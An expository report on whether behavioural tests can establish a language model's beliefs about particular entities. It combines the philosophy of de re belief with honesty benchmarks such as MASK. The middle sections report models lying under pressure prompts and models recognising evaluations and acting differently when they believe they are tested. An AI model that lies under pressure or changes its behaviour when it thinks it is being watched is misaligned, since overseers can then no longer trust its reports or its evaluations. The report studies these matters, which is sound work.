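# Can behavioural tests establish what a language model believes about particular entities?

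## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who want to know what a language model believes mostly ask it questions and score the answers. This is a behavioural test, meaning one that uses only the model's outputs to chosen inputs and does not examine its internal states. Suppose a researcher asks a model what Pelé did for a living, and the model answers that he was a footballer. In ordinary talk, few people would object to saying that the model believes Pelé was a footballer. But this can mean two things. It can mean that the model has a belief about a certain man, the one who won three World Cups with Brazil. Or it can mean only that the model accepts a sentence containing the name "Pelé", whatever it does with other sentences about the same man. The difference matters in practice. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues,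 2026) points out that a model that gets the fact right under "Pelé" may miss it when the question calls him Edson Arantes do Nascimento. The question is whether a behavioural test can ever show that the model has a belief about the man himself.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, defines a large language model, in the strict sense, as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability distribution over which token comes next. Given "Pelé was a Brazilian", a good model assigns a high probability to "footballer" and a very low one to "plumber". Developers train the model by adjusting its numerical parameters until its predictions fit a very large body of text. To make a chatbot, they put the function inside a loop that draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete.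 A second loop, around the first, alternates between the user's messages and the replies. People commonly call this whole system a "language model" too. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same question can get different answers on different runs, so a single answer is weak evidence of what the model believes.

Careful tests allow for this. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives to factual questions when the prompt doesn't pressure it to lie, provided that the answer agrees with its responses to related questions. They start from a simple proposition with a gap in it, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was, or was not, above 5%. They ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and if it is a yes-or-no proposition they add two indirect questions. A second language model then classifies how each reply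 fills the gap. If the replies conflict or show ignorance, Ren and colleagues record that the model has no belief on the point. They include the indirect questions because a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the capital. This is a sensible way to rule out answers that depend on one wording. It helps less with Pelé, because a related question about him will normally contain the name "Pelé" again.

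### Factual questions and self-knowledge questions

A factual question mentions nobody's beliefs. "In what city was J. M. Coetzee born?", which Nishida and colleagues put to their models, is one, and "Was Pelé a footballer?" is another. A self-knowledge question asks the subject what it itself believes or knows. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, a 2026 paper on models' knowledge of their own knowledge, contains a plain example: a prompt that opens "Do you know the answer to the following question?", tells the model to reply only yes or no, and then gives a factual question. "Are there footballers whom you do not know to be footballers?" is a self-knowledge question too, though at first sight it seems to be about football. (A question about what Ralph believes is neither factual nor a self-knowledge question, unless Ralph is the one who has to answer it.)

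Logicians draw the same distinction among sentences. Pratt-Hartmann (2000), in *Total Knowledge*, calls a formula objective if it contains no operator for knowledge, so that it describes the world but not the agent's view of it. In this report, B stands for "the subject believes that", so Bp means that the subject believes that p. Pratt-Hartmann uses K, for knowledge, and *Multi-Agent Only Knowing* uses L, for "knows or believes". Knowledge has to be true and belief does not, but this difference doesn't affect how to read the formulas.

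### Belief that something is so, and belief about a thing

De dicto ("about what is said") belief is belief that a statement is true, while de re ("about the thing") belief is belief about a particular thing. The standard example comes from W. V. Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956). The sentence "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean that Ralph believes there are spies (de dicto) or that there is a particular person he believes to be a spy (de re). Quine called the difference "vast", and added that if Ralph is like most of us, only the first reading is true of him.

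In symbols the two readings contain exactly the same parts:

B∃x Spy(x) (de dicto)

∃x B Spy(x) (de re)

The sign ∃x means "there is at least one thing, call it x, such that", and Spy(x) means "x is a spy". Read from left to right, the de dicto formula means "the subject believes that there is at least one thing such that it is a spy", and the de re formula means "there is at least one thing such that the subject believes that it is a spy". Everything to the right of B is part of what the subject believes, while everything to the left is an outside observer's description of how things are. So in the de re formula the observer picks out the thing, and the x inside the belief refers back to the ∃x outside it. Philosophers call this "quantifying in".

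An example shows why the order matters. Suppose a possible world is a complete way things might be, and a subject believes whatever is true in every world its beliefs leave open. Ralph is sure that exactly one of two colleagues, Ann or Boris, is a spy, but has no idea which. His beliefs leave two worlds open, one where Ann alone is the spy and one where Boris alone is. Both worlds contain a spy, so B∃x Spy(x) is true. Neither Ann nor Boris is a spy in both worlds, so ∃x B Spy(x) is false. If Ralph then sees Boris photographing documents and rules out the world where Boris is innocent, both formulas are true. If one person is a spy in every open world, then every open world contains a spy, so ∃x B Spy(x) implies B∃x Spy(x). The converse fails because the spy can be a different person in different worlds.

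The same point applies to questions with "who" in them. *Beyond knowing that* (2016), a survey of logics of knowledge, credits the logician Jaakko Hintikka with comparing ∃xK(b = x), knowing who b is, with K∃x(b = x), merely knowing that b is someone or other. Here b is a name or description. A detective at the start of a case knows that somebody murdered the victim, K∃x M(x, b). By the end, the detective may know who did it, ∃xK M(x, b).

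Now the report about Pelé has neither form. It contains a name and no quantifier:

B Footballer(Pelé)

This formula is de dicto in structure because the whole statement sits inside the belief. Its de re counterpart is ∃x(x = Pelé ∧ B Footballer(x)), where ∧ means "and". It says that there is someone who is Pelé, and the subject believes of him that he was a footballer. Philosophers disagree about whether the two are equivalent. Michael Nelson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, separates the order of the symbols from two further marks of de re reports. The first is that such a report stays true when the name in it is replaced by another name for the same thing. The second is that it ascribes a property to the thing itself, such as being someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. The grammar of a belief report doesn't settle whether it has these marks.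 On some theories of names, "Sally believes that Bill is happy" has both. On others, its truth also depends on how Sally thinks of Bill, so changing the name can make it false.

A tester who moves from the model's answer to a de re belief about the man takes two steps. The first is from the model's accepting a sentence to its believing what the sentence expresses. For human speakers, Saul Kripke called the principle that justifies this step the disquotation principle. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives, an agent who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. It is usually safe to assume that people meet these three conditions, but for a language model each one needs support. Sincerity is especially awkward because a sincere speaker is usually understood to be one who believes what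 she asserts, so a tester can hardly establish belief by assuming sincerity. The neutral prompts of Ren and colleagues are a practical substitute because they remove the known reasons for saying something else.

The other step, from "the model believes that Pelé was a footballer" to "the model believes of Pelé that he was a footballer", is called exportation because it moves the name "Pelé" out of the scope of "believes". Quine was inclined to allow exportation in general. He also thought that ∃x B Spy(x) made no sense as it stands, because of a case in which Ralph knows one man in two guises.

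### Three questions that one test runs together

Someone who asks whether a factual test reveals a model's beliefs about particular things may be asking whether the model has beliefs at all, which object a given belief is about, or whether a complete list of factual answers would determine all its beliefs about particular things. People confuse these questions and easily mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

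Whether models have beliefs at all is the most familiar of the three questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a single hidden number, infer it from some of a model's answers, and check how well it predicts the others. It predicts them well for highly capable models. However, *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) stresses that two models, or one model on two occasions, can give the same answer now and yet respond differently to new evidence. Shanahan instead asks when the word "belief" is apt, and finds it more apt as a system gains ways of observing the world and acting in it.

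Even if the answer is yes, it does not follow that anyone knows which objects the beliefs are about. One of Smolin and Wilder's tasks gives the model a patient's clinical and demographic data and asks about chronic kidney disease. The hidden number then measures how strongly the model believes that the patient has the disease. But the model has only the record to go on, so its belief could be about the particular person surveyed, or it could be that whoever fits the record probably has kidney disease. The number would predict the answers equally well in both cases, and Smolin and Wilder had no need to choose between them. With Pelé, the model has a name and a great many sentences containing it, which may or may not be enough for a belief to be about him.

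The question about the complete list is the least familiar, and it survives even if one settles the other two by decree. Imagine a subject that certainly has beliefs, and whose names each denote one fixed object, with a name for every object there is. A tester with unlimited time goes through every objective sentence of the language and notes whether the subject believes it. Does the finished list determine everything else that the subject believes? One would expect so. In a language without quantifiers it does, given the usual assumption that the subject is right about its own beliefs. Once the language contains ∃, it need not. Pratt-Hartmann describes two agents who know exactly the same objective sentences and still differ over a sentence of this form, where ¬ means "not" and K may give way to B:

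K∃x(P(x) ∧ ¬K P(x))

With "footballer" for P, the formula means that the agent knows there is some footballer whom it does not know to be one. Most people would say this of themselves, and the self-knowledge question about unknown footballers tests for it. The formula also involves quantifying in, because the ∃x outside the inner K binds the x inside it. *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (2010) mentions the general fact behind the example, which is that in the quantified language objective formulas alone cannot characterise every state of belief. The list is therefore incomplete even for idealised agents, regardless of any doubts about machine minds or about what names refer to.

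### Why it matters: lies and honesty

Much of the interest in what models believe comes from wanting to know whether they lie. On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a speaker lies to someone by making a statement the speaker believes to be false, intending the listener to believe it is true. The statement need not actually be false, and a speaker who repeats a falsehood in good faith does not lie. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that he is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. Checking a model's statements against the facts is therefore not enough to sort them into lies and mistakes; one also has to know what the model believes.

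Ren and colleagues measure honesty by comparing what a model says under pressure with the belief they elicited from it in neutral conditions. They count a lie when the two conflict, and they don't count one when they found no stable belief. Among ten models from early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The accuracy of these figures depends on how accurately Ren and colleagues identified each model's beliefs.

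Comparing what a model says with what it believes is harder when an entity has more than one name. Suppose a tester establishes that a model believes Pelé was a footballer, and the model later writes, under pressure from a user, that Edson Arantes do Nascimento never played football. If the model believes both names refer to the same man, it has contradicted its own belief. If it doesn't, it may be mistaken, as Lois Lane is mistaken rather than lying when she denies that Clark Kent is strong because she doesn't know he is Superman. A tester who asked only about "Pelé" cannot tell whether the model contradicted its belief or made a mistake.

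Developers also rely on the notion of belief. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and nobody can check whether Claude does so without some way of finding out what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty as accurately reporting one's beliefs. It proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even when the feedback is always correct, because an agent that gives the answers its evaluators would mark as true earns the same rewards as one that reports what it believes. The theorem concerns training, not testing. It also assumes that every variable in the environment has a unique name and that a question picks out its variable by that name, an idealisation that bears on the case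 of Pelé.

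## What behaviour can show about belief in general

How much a model's answers can prove about its beliefs depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. The same answers can be close to proof of a belief on one view and only circumstantial evidence on another.

Interpretationism, the view most favourable to behavioural tests, holds that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain and predict its behaviour. In the version that Smolin and Wilder take from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. If interpretationism is true, a behavioural test can establish belief outright, because belief requires nothing beyond the success of such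 predictions. The only remaining risk is the ordinary one of induction, that a model that has behaved as if it had a belief on a thousand prompts may not do so on the next.

Even so, the test may not single out one belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt a view of this kind and give the example of someone who gets to the office and says he left his keycard at home. He might believe he left it in the bedroom, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket. Many such beliefs predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which of them he has. Predictions also depend on desires, not just beliefs. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and so work back from what it does to what it believes. Nobody has a comparable list of what language models want, if they want anything. A false answer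 could therefore come from a mistaken model that is trying to inform, or from a model that knows the truth and is trying to deceive.

On dispositional views, to believe something is to have certain tendencies. Someone who believes that the ice is thin tends to keep off it, to warn other people and to say "yes" when asked whether it is thin. If only outward tendencies count, a behavioural test samples what the belief consists in, much as dropping a few glasses from a batch tests whether the batch is fragile. If tendencies to think and feel also count, outputs show only part of the belief. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) explains that economists often define credences, or degrees of belief, strictly in terms of outward behaviour. L. J. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms, exactly one assignment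 of probabilities represents the agent as maximising expected utility. For a behaviourist, those probabilities are the agent's credences, and enough choices would reveal them.

On representational views, by contrast, a belief is an internal state with the right content, for example a sentence in an inner "language of thought". Behaviour is an effect of belief, so test results are evidence of belief in the way that symptoms are evidence of a disease. The evidence can be very strong, but something other than a belief could always have produced the same outputs. Interpretationists can agree that an internal state of this kind would be enough for belief, but they deny that it is necessary.

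### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder designed an experiment to test the interpretationist's condition. They collected 500 cases in each of three domains, and in every case the model faces one unknown yes-or-no fact. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a given player is one. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and forecasts which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

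Each of nine models gave sixteen outputs for every case. One is a numerical probability, two are multiple-choice judgements of how likely the fact is, and the other thirteen are decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions come in matching sets. Suppose a bet gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain is rp − (1 − p), which is positive exactly when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, the cut-off is 20%. A model with a settled degree of belief should accept that bet in exactly the cases where it would screen the patient under the instruction "screen if the probability is at least 20%". It should also decide the same way when told that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one.

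Smolin and Wilder then supposed that behind all sixteen outputs for a case there is a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. This supposition would be empty without some limit on how z produces the outputs, since one real number can encode any behaviour at all if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough. So they required very simple rules. For a yes-or-no decision j, where aⱼ = 1 means that the model takes the action, the rule is

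logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(z/(1 − z)), and αⱼ and βⱼ are constants that they fitted to the data for each decision. Because βⱼ is positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, which gives its effective threshold for that decision. For the numerical probability the rule is

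a | z ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

This distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has mean z, so it puts z on the same scale as the probabilities the model reports. The constant φ measures how tightly the reports cluster around z. The multiple-choice judgements follow a logit rule much like the one for decisions. Given z, the sixteen outputs are independent, so z has to account for everything they have in common.

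Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on one set of cases and tested the predictions on new ones. They inferred z from a model's three judgements of likelihood to predict its thirteen decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the judgements. For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (the concordance), compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variance in the outputs (R²). Weaker models scored much lower on both measures. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible rules did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate even when both the domain and the framing of the decision were new.

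For an interpretationist, this is good evidence that capable models believe propositions. If each answer came from a separate habit tied to the wording of its prompt, it is unlikely that one number could use the same rule to link a stated probability about werewolves to a bet about a survey experiment. Someone with a representational view will find this less convincing. A program could calculate a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure history, then feed the score into sixteen simple output rules. It would fit the statistical model perfectly, but few people would say that it believed anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic can grant all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

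They also looked at whether a belief belongs to the model or only to one conversation with it. Two of the models reasoned about the same case several separate times and gave several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. So a model tends to hold the same beliefs across conversations, but it can also come to believe something in one conversation that it does not believe in another.

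None of this shows which patient or player a belief is about, because the experimenters fix that in advance. Each case has its own z, and they decide which sixteen answers belong to it before they fit anything. In the kidney domain, all sixteen prompts repeat the same profile word for word. In Werewolf, they all use the same name for the target player, "Jamie" in one example, so the model can distinguish Jamie from the seven other players by name alone. To find out whether the belief is about the patient and not merely the profile, a tester would have to describe one patient in two ways without telling the model that both descriptions refer to the same patient.

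### MASK and its current use

The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues uses a simpler measure of belief, the consistent answer to neutral questions described above. A "pressure prompt" then gives the model a reason to say something false. Besides honesty, the benchmark measures accuracy by comparing the model's belief with the true answer. A model that believes a wrong figure for the US poverty rate, and sticks to it under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

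The pressure prompts never claim that new evidence has come to light, since this could change the model's belief instead of leading it to lie. The model that judges the replies counts non-committal phrases such as "some people say" as no answer. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

Developers still use MASK, in some cases to support claims about safety. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses the 1,000 public MASK questions to measure deception, defined as the rate at which the model knowingly makes false statements. Earlier that year xAI had set a limit of 50% on this rate. Its Grok Code Fast 1 model then scored 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The more recent *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives rates of 1.90% for Grok 4.6 and 0.67% for Grok 4.5. But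 these figures come from "MASK-Rectified", a version that no longer counts a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, so nobody can tell from the figures alone how much of the drop is due to more honest models.

Anthropic also uses the benchmark. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a MASK honesty rate of 95.4% for that model and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 also includes a MASK test. Anthropic describes this model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more readily follows instructions to say things it knows are untrue if it thinks they will do little harm.

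### Role play and changes of belief

xAI's correction responds to a real difficulty, which Smith and colleagues illustrate with a MASK prompt. The prompt makes the model a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House after a security incident, and the President arrives and asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was. But it also described itself snapping to attention and keeping its face a mask of calm, as a novelist might. MASK would count this as a lie. An actor who says false things on stage is not lying, however, and it is doubtful that Gemini believed there was a President to deceive.

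Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in ordinary use. The larger and newer models rated most of them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of a MASK prompt's writer, it often named an AI safety researcher. This evidence is imperfect because the question invites suspicion. Test recognition is probably a bigger problem with newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected its behaviour. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%.

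A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer, and then found it very hard to get it to admit to being Gemini. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. After most MASK prompts, too, the model told the truth about itself when it was told it could stop role-playing and was asked. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed its belief about its own identity. If so, a tester who compared its claim to be Qwen with its answer in a neutral conversation would mistake a false belief for a lie.

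This is a serious problem for lie detection, which requires carrying a belief over from one context to another. It is less serious for someone who only wants to know what a model believes in a given context. Smith and colleagues say that questioning the model is often enough for that, provided that its answers stay consistent when the tester rephrases the questions. This doesn't work if the model keeps up a lie within that context, because its answers will be consistent then too. Smolin and Wilder's results on reasoning also suggest describing beliefs as varying between conversations, in which case a tester should say which conversation a belief belongs to. People's beliefs also change with new evidence, but a single sentence rarely changes who a person believes they are.

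When people say one thing and act on another, their actions reveal the mismatch. Watching what a chatbot does is less help with these doubts, because its assertions and actions are both text. Even the bets in Smolin and Wilder's experiment are only words about bets, with nothing at stake. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in models that act through software tools, though they warn that behaviour outside the laboratory has more possible explanations and can be even harder to label.

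### Do the measurements track degrees of belief?

Keeling and Street think it quite possible that, even if language models have credences, the usual methods would not find them and most of the credences researchers attribute to models are wrong. This doubt would remain even if nobody ever asked a model to play a role.

The simplest method is to ask a model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but one randomly drawn reply is weak evidence. A better method is to ask who directed the film a hundred times and count the answers, but the count depends on settings that the user chooses. One of these is the temperature T, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens. The model first gives each token k a score xₖ, and the probability of the token is then

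pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

If the only candidates are "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 0, the probability of "yes" is 88% at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. The model's parameters are the same in all three cases, so it would be odd to say that its belief had changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and allowing every token to be drawn. This removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think that the frequencies reflect a credence.

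The remaining method is to read the probability of "yes" directly. Here the trouble is that the model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas credences attach to propositions. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to get from one to the other. They ask the model whether it is the case that p, add up the probabilities of every way of assenting to get as(p), add up those of every way of dissenting to get ds(p), and define the credence as

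cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing by the sum leaves out evasive replies, which would otherwise make the credence too low. Keeling and Street consider a principle of this form and reject it because of words such as "probably" and "unsure", which express an attitude to p without affirming or denying it. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out such hedged replies because they regard "I am quite sure that p" as an assertion of p together with a comment on the speaker's own state, and they count only the assertion. It isn't clear that this works for "probably". A model that gave 90% of its probability to "probably", 1% to "yes" and 1% to "no" would get a credence of one half, which seems too low. Rewording a question can also change the probabilities, so the formula would need some reason to prefer one wording.

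Smolin and Wilder's approach avoids much of this by treating each output as a noisy measurement of z, as several thermometers might measure one temperature, rather than identifying a credence with the answer to any one question. They can then check how good each measurement is. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This is a good reply on interpretationist terms. However, Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean real mental states that cause behaviour, and predictive success does not show that z is such a state.

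Another idea is to plant a belief in a model by training it on documents that treat a falsehood as true, then test whether a given method detects the belief. But as Smith and colleagues point out, one must first check that the training produced the belief, and the only ways to check are the methods under test. Such training sometimes fails, especially if the falsehood is implausible.

### Representation without belief

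Hofweber and colleagues also have an argument that better measurement could not answer. Even if a model's internal states represent the world, it doesn't follow that any of them are beliefs, because imagining is a kind of representation too. Imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you are not is no mistake, but if you believe it, your belief is defective simply because it is false. Truth is the standard for beliefs, whereas the standard for the internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text is how much they help with prediction. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the text best, it would fully meet that standard, and so, the argument goes, it would not be made of beliefs.

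Hofweber and colleagues do not think this rules out belief in all language models. Developers usually train a chatbot further by rewarding replies that human raters prefer, and if raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the internal states are for. Adding a camera, or training on text chosen for its truth, might have the same effect. They admit that raters can reward only what they think is true, but our senses also give us only the appearance of things. The models that people test for beliefs have nearly always had this further training, so the argument is weaker against them than it first seems.

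Defining belief by what a state is for has an awkward consequence for behavioural tests, because what a state is for depends on its history. Two models could give the same outputs to every prompt although developers had trained only one of them for truthfulness, and on this account only that one might have beliefs. A tester would need to know how each was made. Interpretationists would deny that the two models differed in belief, and it is hard to see how an experiment could settle the matter. Hofweber and colleagues add that their formula for credence captures only "revealed" belief and fails for a model that has learned to lie.

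### The look-up table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known argument that behaviour alone is never enough. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and gives the next line. It would pass any conversational test of that length just by looking up replies. Block was writing about intelligence, but the argument also applies to belief. The machine's answers about Pelé would be consistent across any number of rephrasings, and it would do as well as a real believer on Smolin and Wilder's sixteen outputs.

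The lookup table argument seems logically right, unless one accepts, as a strict interpretationist might, that the table has beliefs. It shows that no set of outputs entails belief on a representational view. But it is a much weaker reason to doubt the evidence about actual models, because no such table could exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens. Even if only one in 10^300 of them made sense, the table would need 10^170 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A model with a trillion parameters must produce most of its answers in some more compact way, and keeping track of facts is an obvious candidate. This reasoning adds only one modest piece of evidence to the model's outputs, which is its size. The size rules out the table, but not every other mechanism that might work without beliefs. Smith and colleagues mention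 the table for the opposite purpose, to show that it could contain lies that no inspection of its insides would reveal, since the stored replies need have nothing in common.

### Where the word "belief" is at home

Shanahan doesn't dispute any of these theories as such, because he prefers to ask how people use words. In his view, the word "belief" originally applied to creatures that find things out and then change what they say and do. He imagines someone asking whether that pot over there is full of water. A person can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't, however well it talks, so he thinks calling its states "beliefs" needs a caveat. It is still natural to say that a chatbot thinks you wrote a paper you never wrote, and saying so helps to make sense of what it says next.

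The caveat matters less for newer systems, as Shanahan expected. In 2024 he named images, web pages, running code and robot bodies as steps towards the full use of the word "belief". Developers now routinely test models on operating computers and browsers, and a model that can open a folder to check whether a file is there, and correct itself if it isn't, does something close to looking in the pot. But a speaker can pick out the pot by pointing, without a name or description, whereas a model that has only read about Pelé must rely on names and descriptions to pick him out.

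## What makes a belief a belief about one particular thing

Someone who identifies things by description can think of one thing under two descriptions without realising it. Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* uses such a case to set out the standard problem about de re belief. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and he believes that this man is a spy. He also knows a little about a grey-haired man, a respected local figure whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach, and he is sure that this man is not a spy. Ralph doesn't realise that they are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. The problem is whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy.

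Let h stand for "the man in the brown hat", s for "the man seen at the beach" and o for "Ortcutt". The story then comes to this:

B Spy(h)

B ¬Spy(s)

h = s = o

Ralph isn't confused about what spies are, so he does not believe that the man seen at the beach is a spy, ¬B Spy(s). Now consider ∃x B Spy(x), which is true if "B Spy(x)" is true of at least one object. To evaluate it, we have to ask of each object whether Ralph believes it to be a spy. For Ortcutt, the answer is yes if we call him h and no if we call him s. But h and s are the same man, and the variable x stands for the man himself without describing him in either way. So there is no answer to whether "B Spy(x)" is true of Ortcutt, and ∃x B Spy(x) has no clear meaning.

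If Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy whatever anyone calls him, then Ralph believes that the man seen at the beach is a spy, although he sincerely denies it. Quine still wanted to keep de re reports, because it is useful to be able to say "There is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy." He therefore distinguished two relations. Ralph can believe a proposition, and then it matters how the man is described. Ralph can also believe a property *of* a man, as when he believes spyhood of Ortcutt. The name is then not part of what Ralph believes, so any name for the man will do.

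Exportation is the inference from believing a proposition to believing something of a particular person, and Quine thought it was valid in general. Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy. That man is Ortcutt, so Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy. Ralph also believes that the man seen at the beach, who is Ortcutt too, is not a spy, so he believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Quine accepted both conclusions but denied that they show Ralph contradicting himself, because no rule combines them into a belief of Ortcutt that he both is and is not a spy.

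### Knowing who someone is

Hintikka kept the formula ∃x B Spy(x) and read it in terms of possible worlds, as requiring one individual who is a spy in every world that Ralph's beliefs leave open. A name or description c can denote different individuals in different worlds, so B Spy(c) does not imply ∃x B Spy(x) without a further premise. Aloni, in *Knowing-who in quantified epistemic logic*, gives the premise as

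∃x B(x = c)

This is Hintikka's formula for knowing who c is, with B in place of K, so it means only that the subject has a definite opinion about who c is. To check the inference, let d be the individual who is c in every open world. If c is a spy in all of those worlds, so is d, and so the subject believes of someone, namely d, that they are a spy. The same reasoning works for any other property p, so Bp(c) yields ∃x Bp(x). (If p itself mentions the subject's beliefs, one must also assume that the subject is consistent and is right about what it does and doesn't believe.) In the case of Ann and Boris, "the spy" denotes a different person in each open world, so the premise is false and exportation fails, as it should.

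Because beliefs can be wrong, d need not be the person who really is c. Suppose Ralph is convinced that Boris stole some plans, but Ann stole them. "The thief" denotes Boris in all his open worlds. If he comes to believe that the thief is armed, he believes it of Boris and not of Ann, which seems right.

Ortcutt's case is harder. If Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, then Ortcutt is a spy in every open world. If Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy, then Ortcutt is not a spy in any of them. Both can hold only if there are no open worlds, which would mean that Ralph believes everything. Hintikka's original logic can therefore accommodate both of Quine's conclusions only if Ralph is inconsistent, which he is not.

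It also seems too strict to require that we know who someone is before we can have a belief about them. Chisholm (1976), in *Knowledge and Belief*, points out that one can see a stranger on a street corner and believe of him that he has a hat on without knowing who he is. Hintikka could reply that there is more than one way to know who someone is. *Beyond knowing that* explains that he distinguished being able to point Bill out at a party from knowing that Bill is the mayor. If being able to point someone out is enough, Chisholm's stranger is not a counterexample. But a true answer to a "who" question is not always enough. Someone who asks who gave the first speech learns nothing from the reply "the first speaker", and Hintikka required that an answer leave the questioner knowing who the person is. He admitted that the criteria for this vary a great deal.

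### The shortest spy

Kaplan (1968), in *Quantifying In*, first found a justification for exportation and then showed that it justified too much. He began by defining de re belief in terms of de dicto belief. Ralph believes x to be F if and only if

∃α(α denotes x ∧ Ralph believes "α is F")

Here α is any name or description. The quantifier ranges over these expressions, not over men, so Quine's difficulty about the variable does not arise. The definition also gives Quine's results about Ortcutt, since Ralph believes he is a spy under one description and not a spy under another, but does not believe both under any single description. Exportation is also valid, because if Ralph believes "the man in the brown hat is a spy", then "the man in the brown hat" is the α the definition needs.

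Now suppose that Ralph, like most people, suspects nobody in particular. He believes that there are spies, and that no two of them are exactly the same height, so he concludes that one of them is the shortest. The argument runs:

1. Ralph believes that the shortest spy is a spy.
2. There is in fact exactly one shortest spy.
3. So, by exportation, Ralph believes of the shortest spy that he is a spy.
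4. So there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

In its ordinary sense, the last line would interest the FBI, but Ralph's opinions about how tall spies are would not. Exportation has removed the difference between B∃x Spy(x) (Ralph believes that there are spies) and ∃x B Spy(x) (there is someone Ralph believes to be a spy), which Quine had called vast. The argument works even if two spies are the same height. No two people have exactly the same time and place of birth, so Kaplan orders spies by time of birth and breaks ties by the distance of their birthplaces from fixed points in space. He calls the first spy in this order "the least spy".

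Kaplan traces the problem to denotation, which relates a name to an object without involving the believer, Ralph. English speakers can all form much the same descriptions, so on the simple definition they can all have beliefs about the same people. Numerals are standard names, whose reference depends only on linguistic convention, but people have no such names. Kaplan therefore wanted a relation between the believer, the name and the object. The name must denote the object, be *of* it for Ralph, and be *vivid*.

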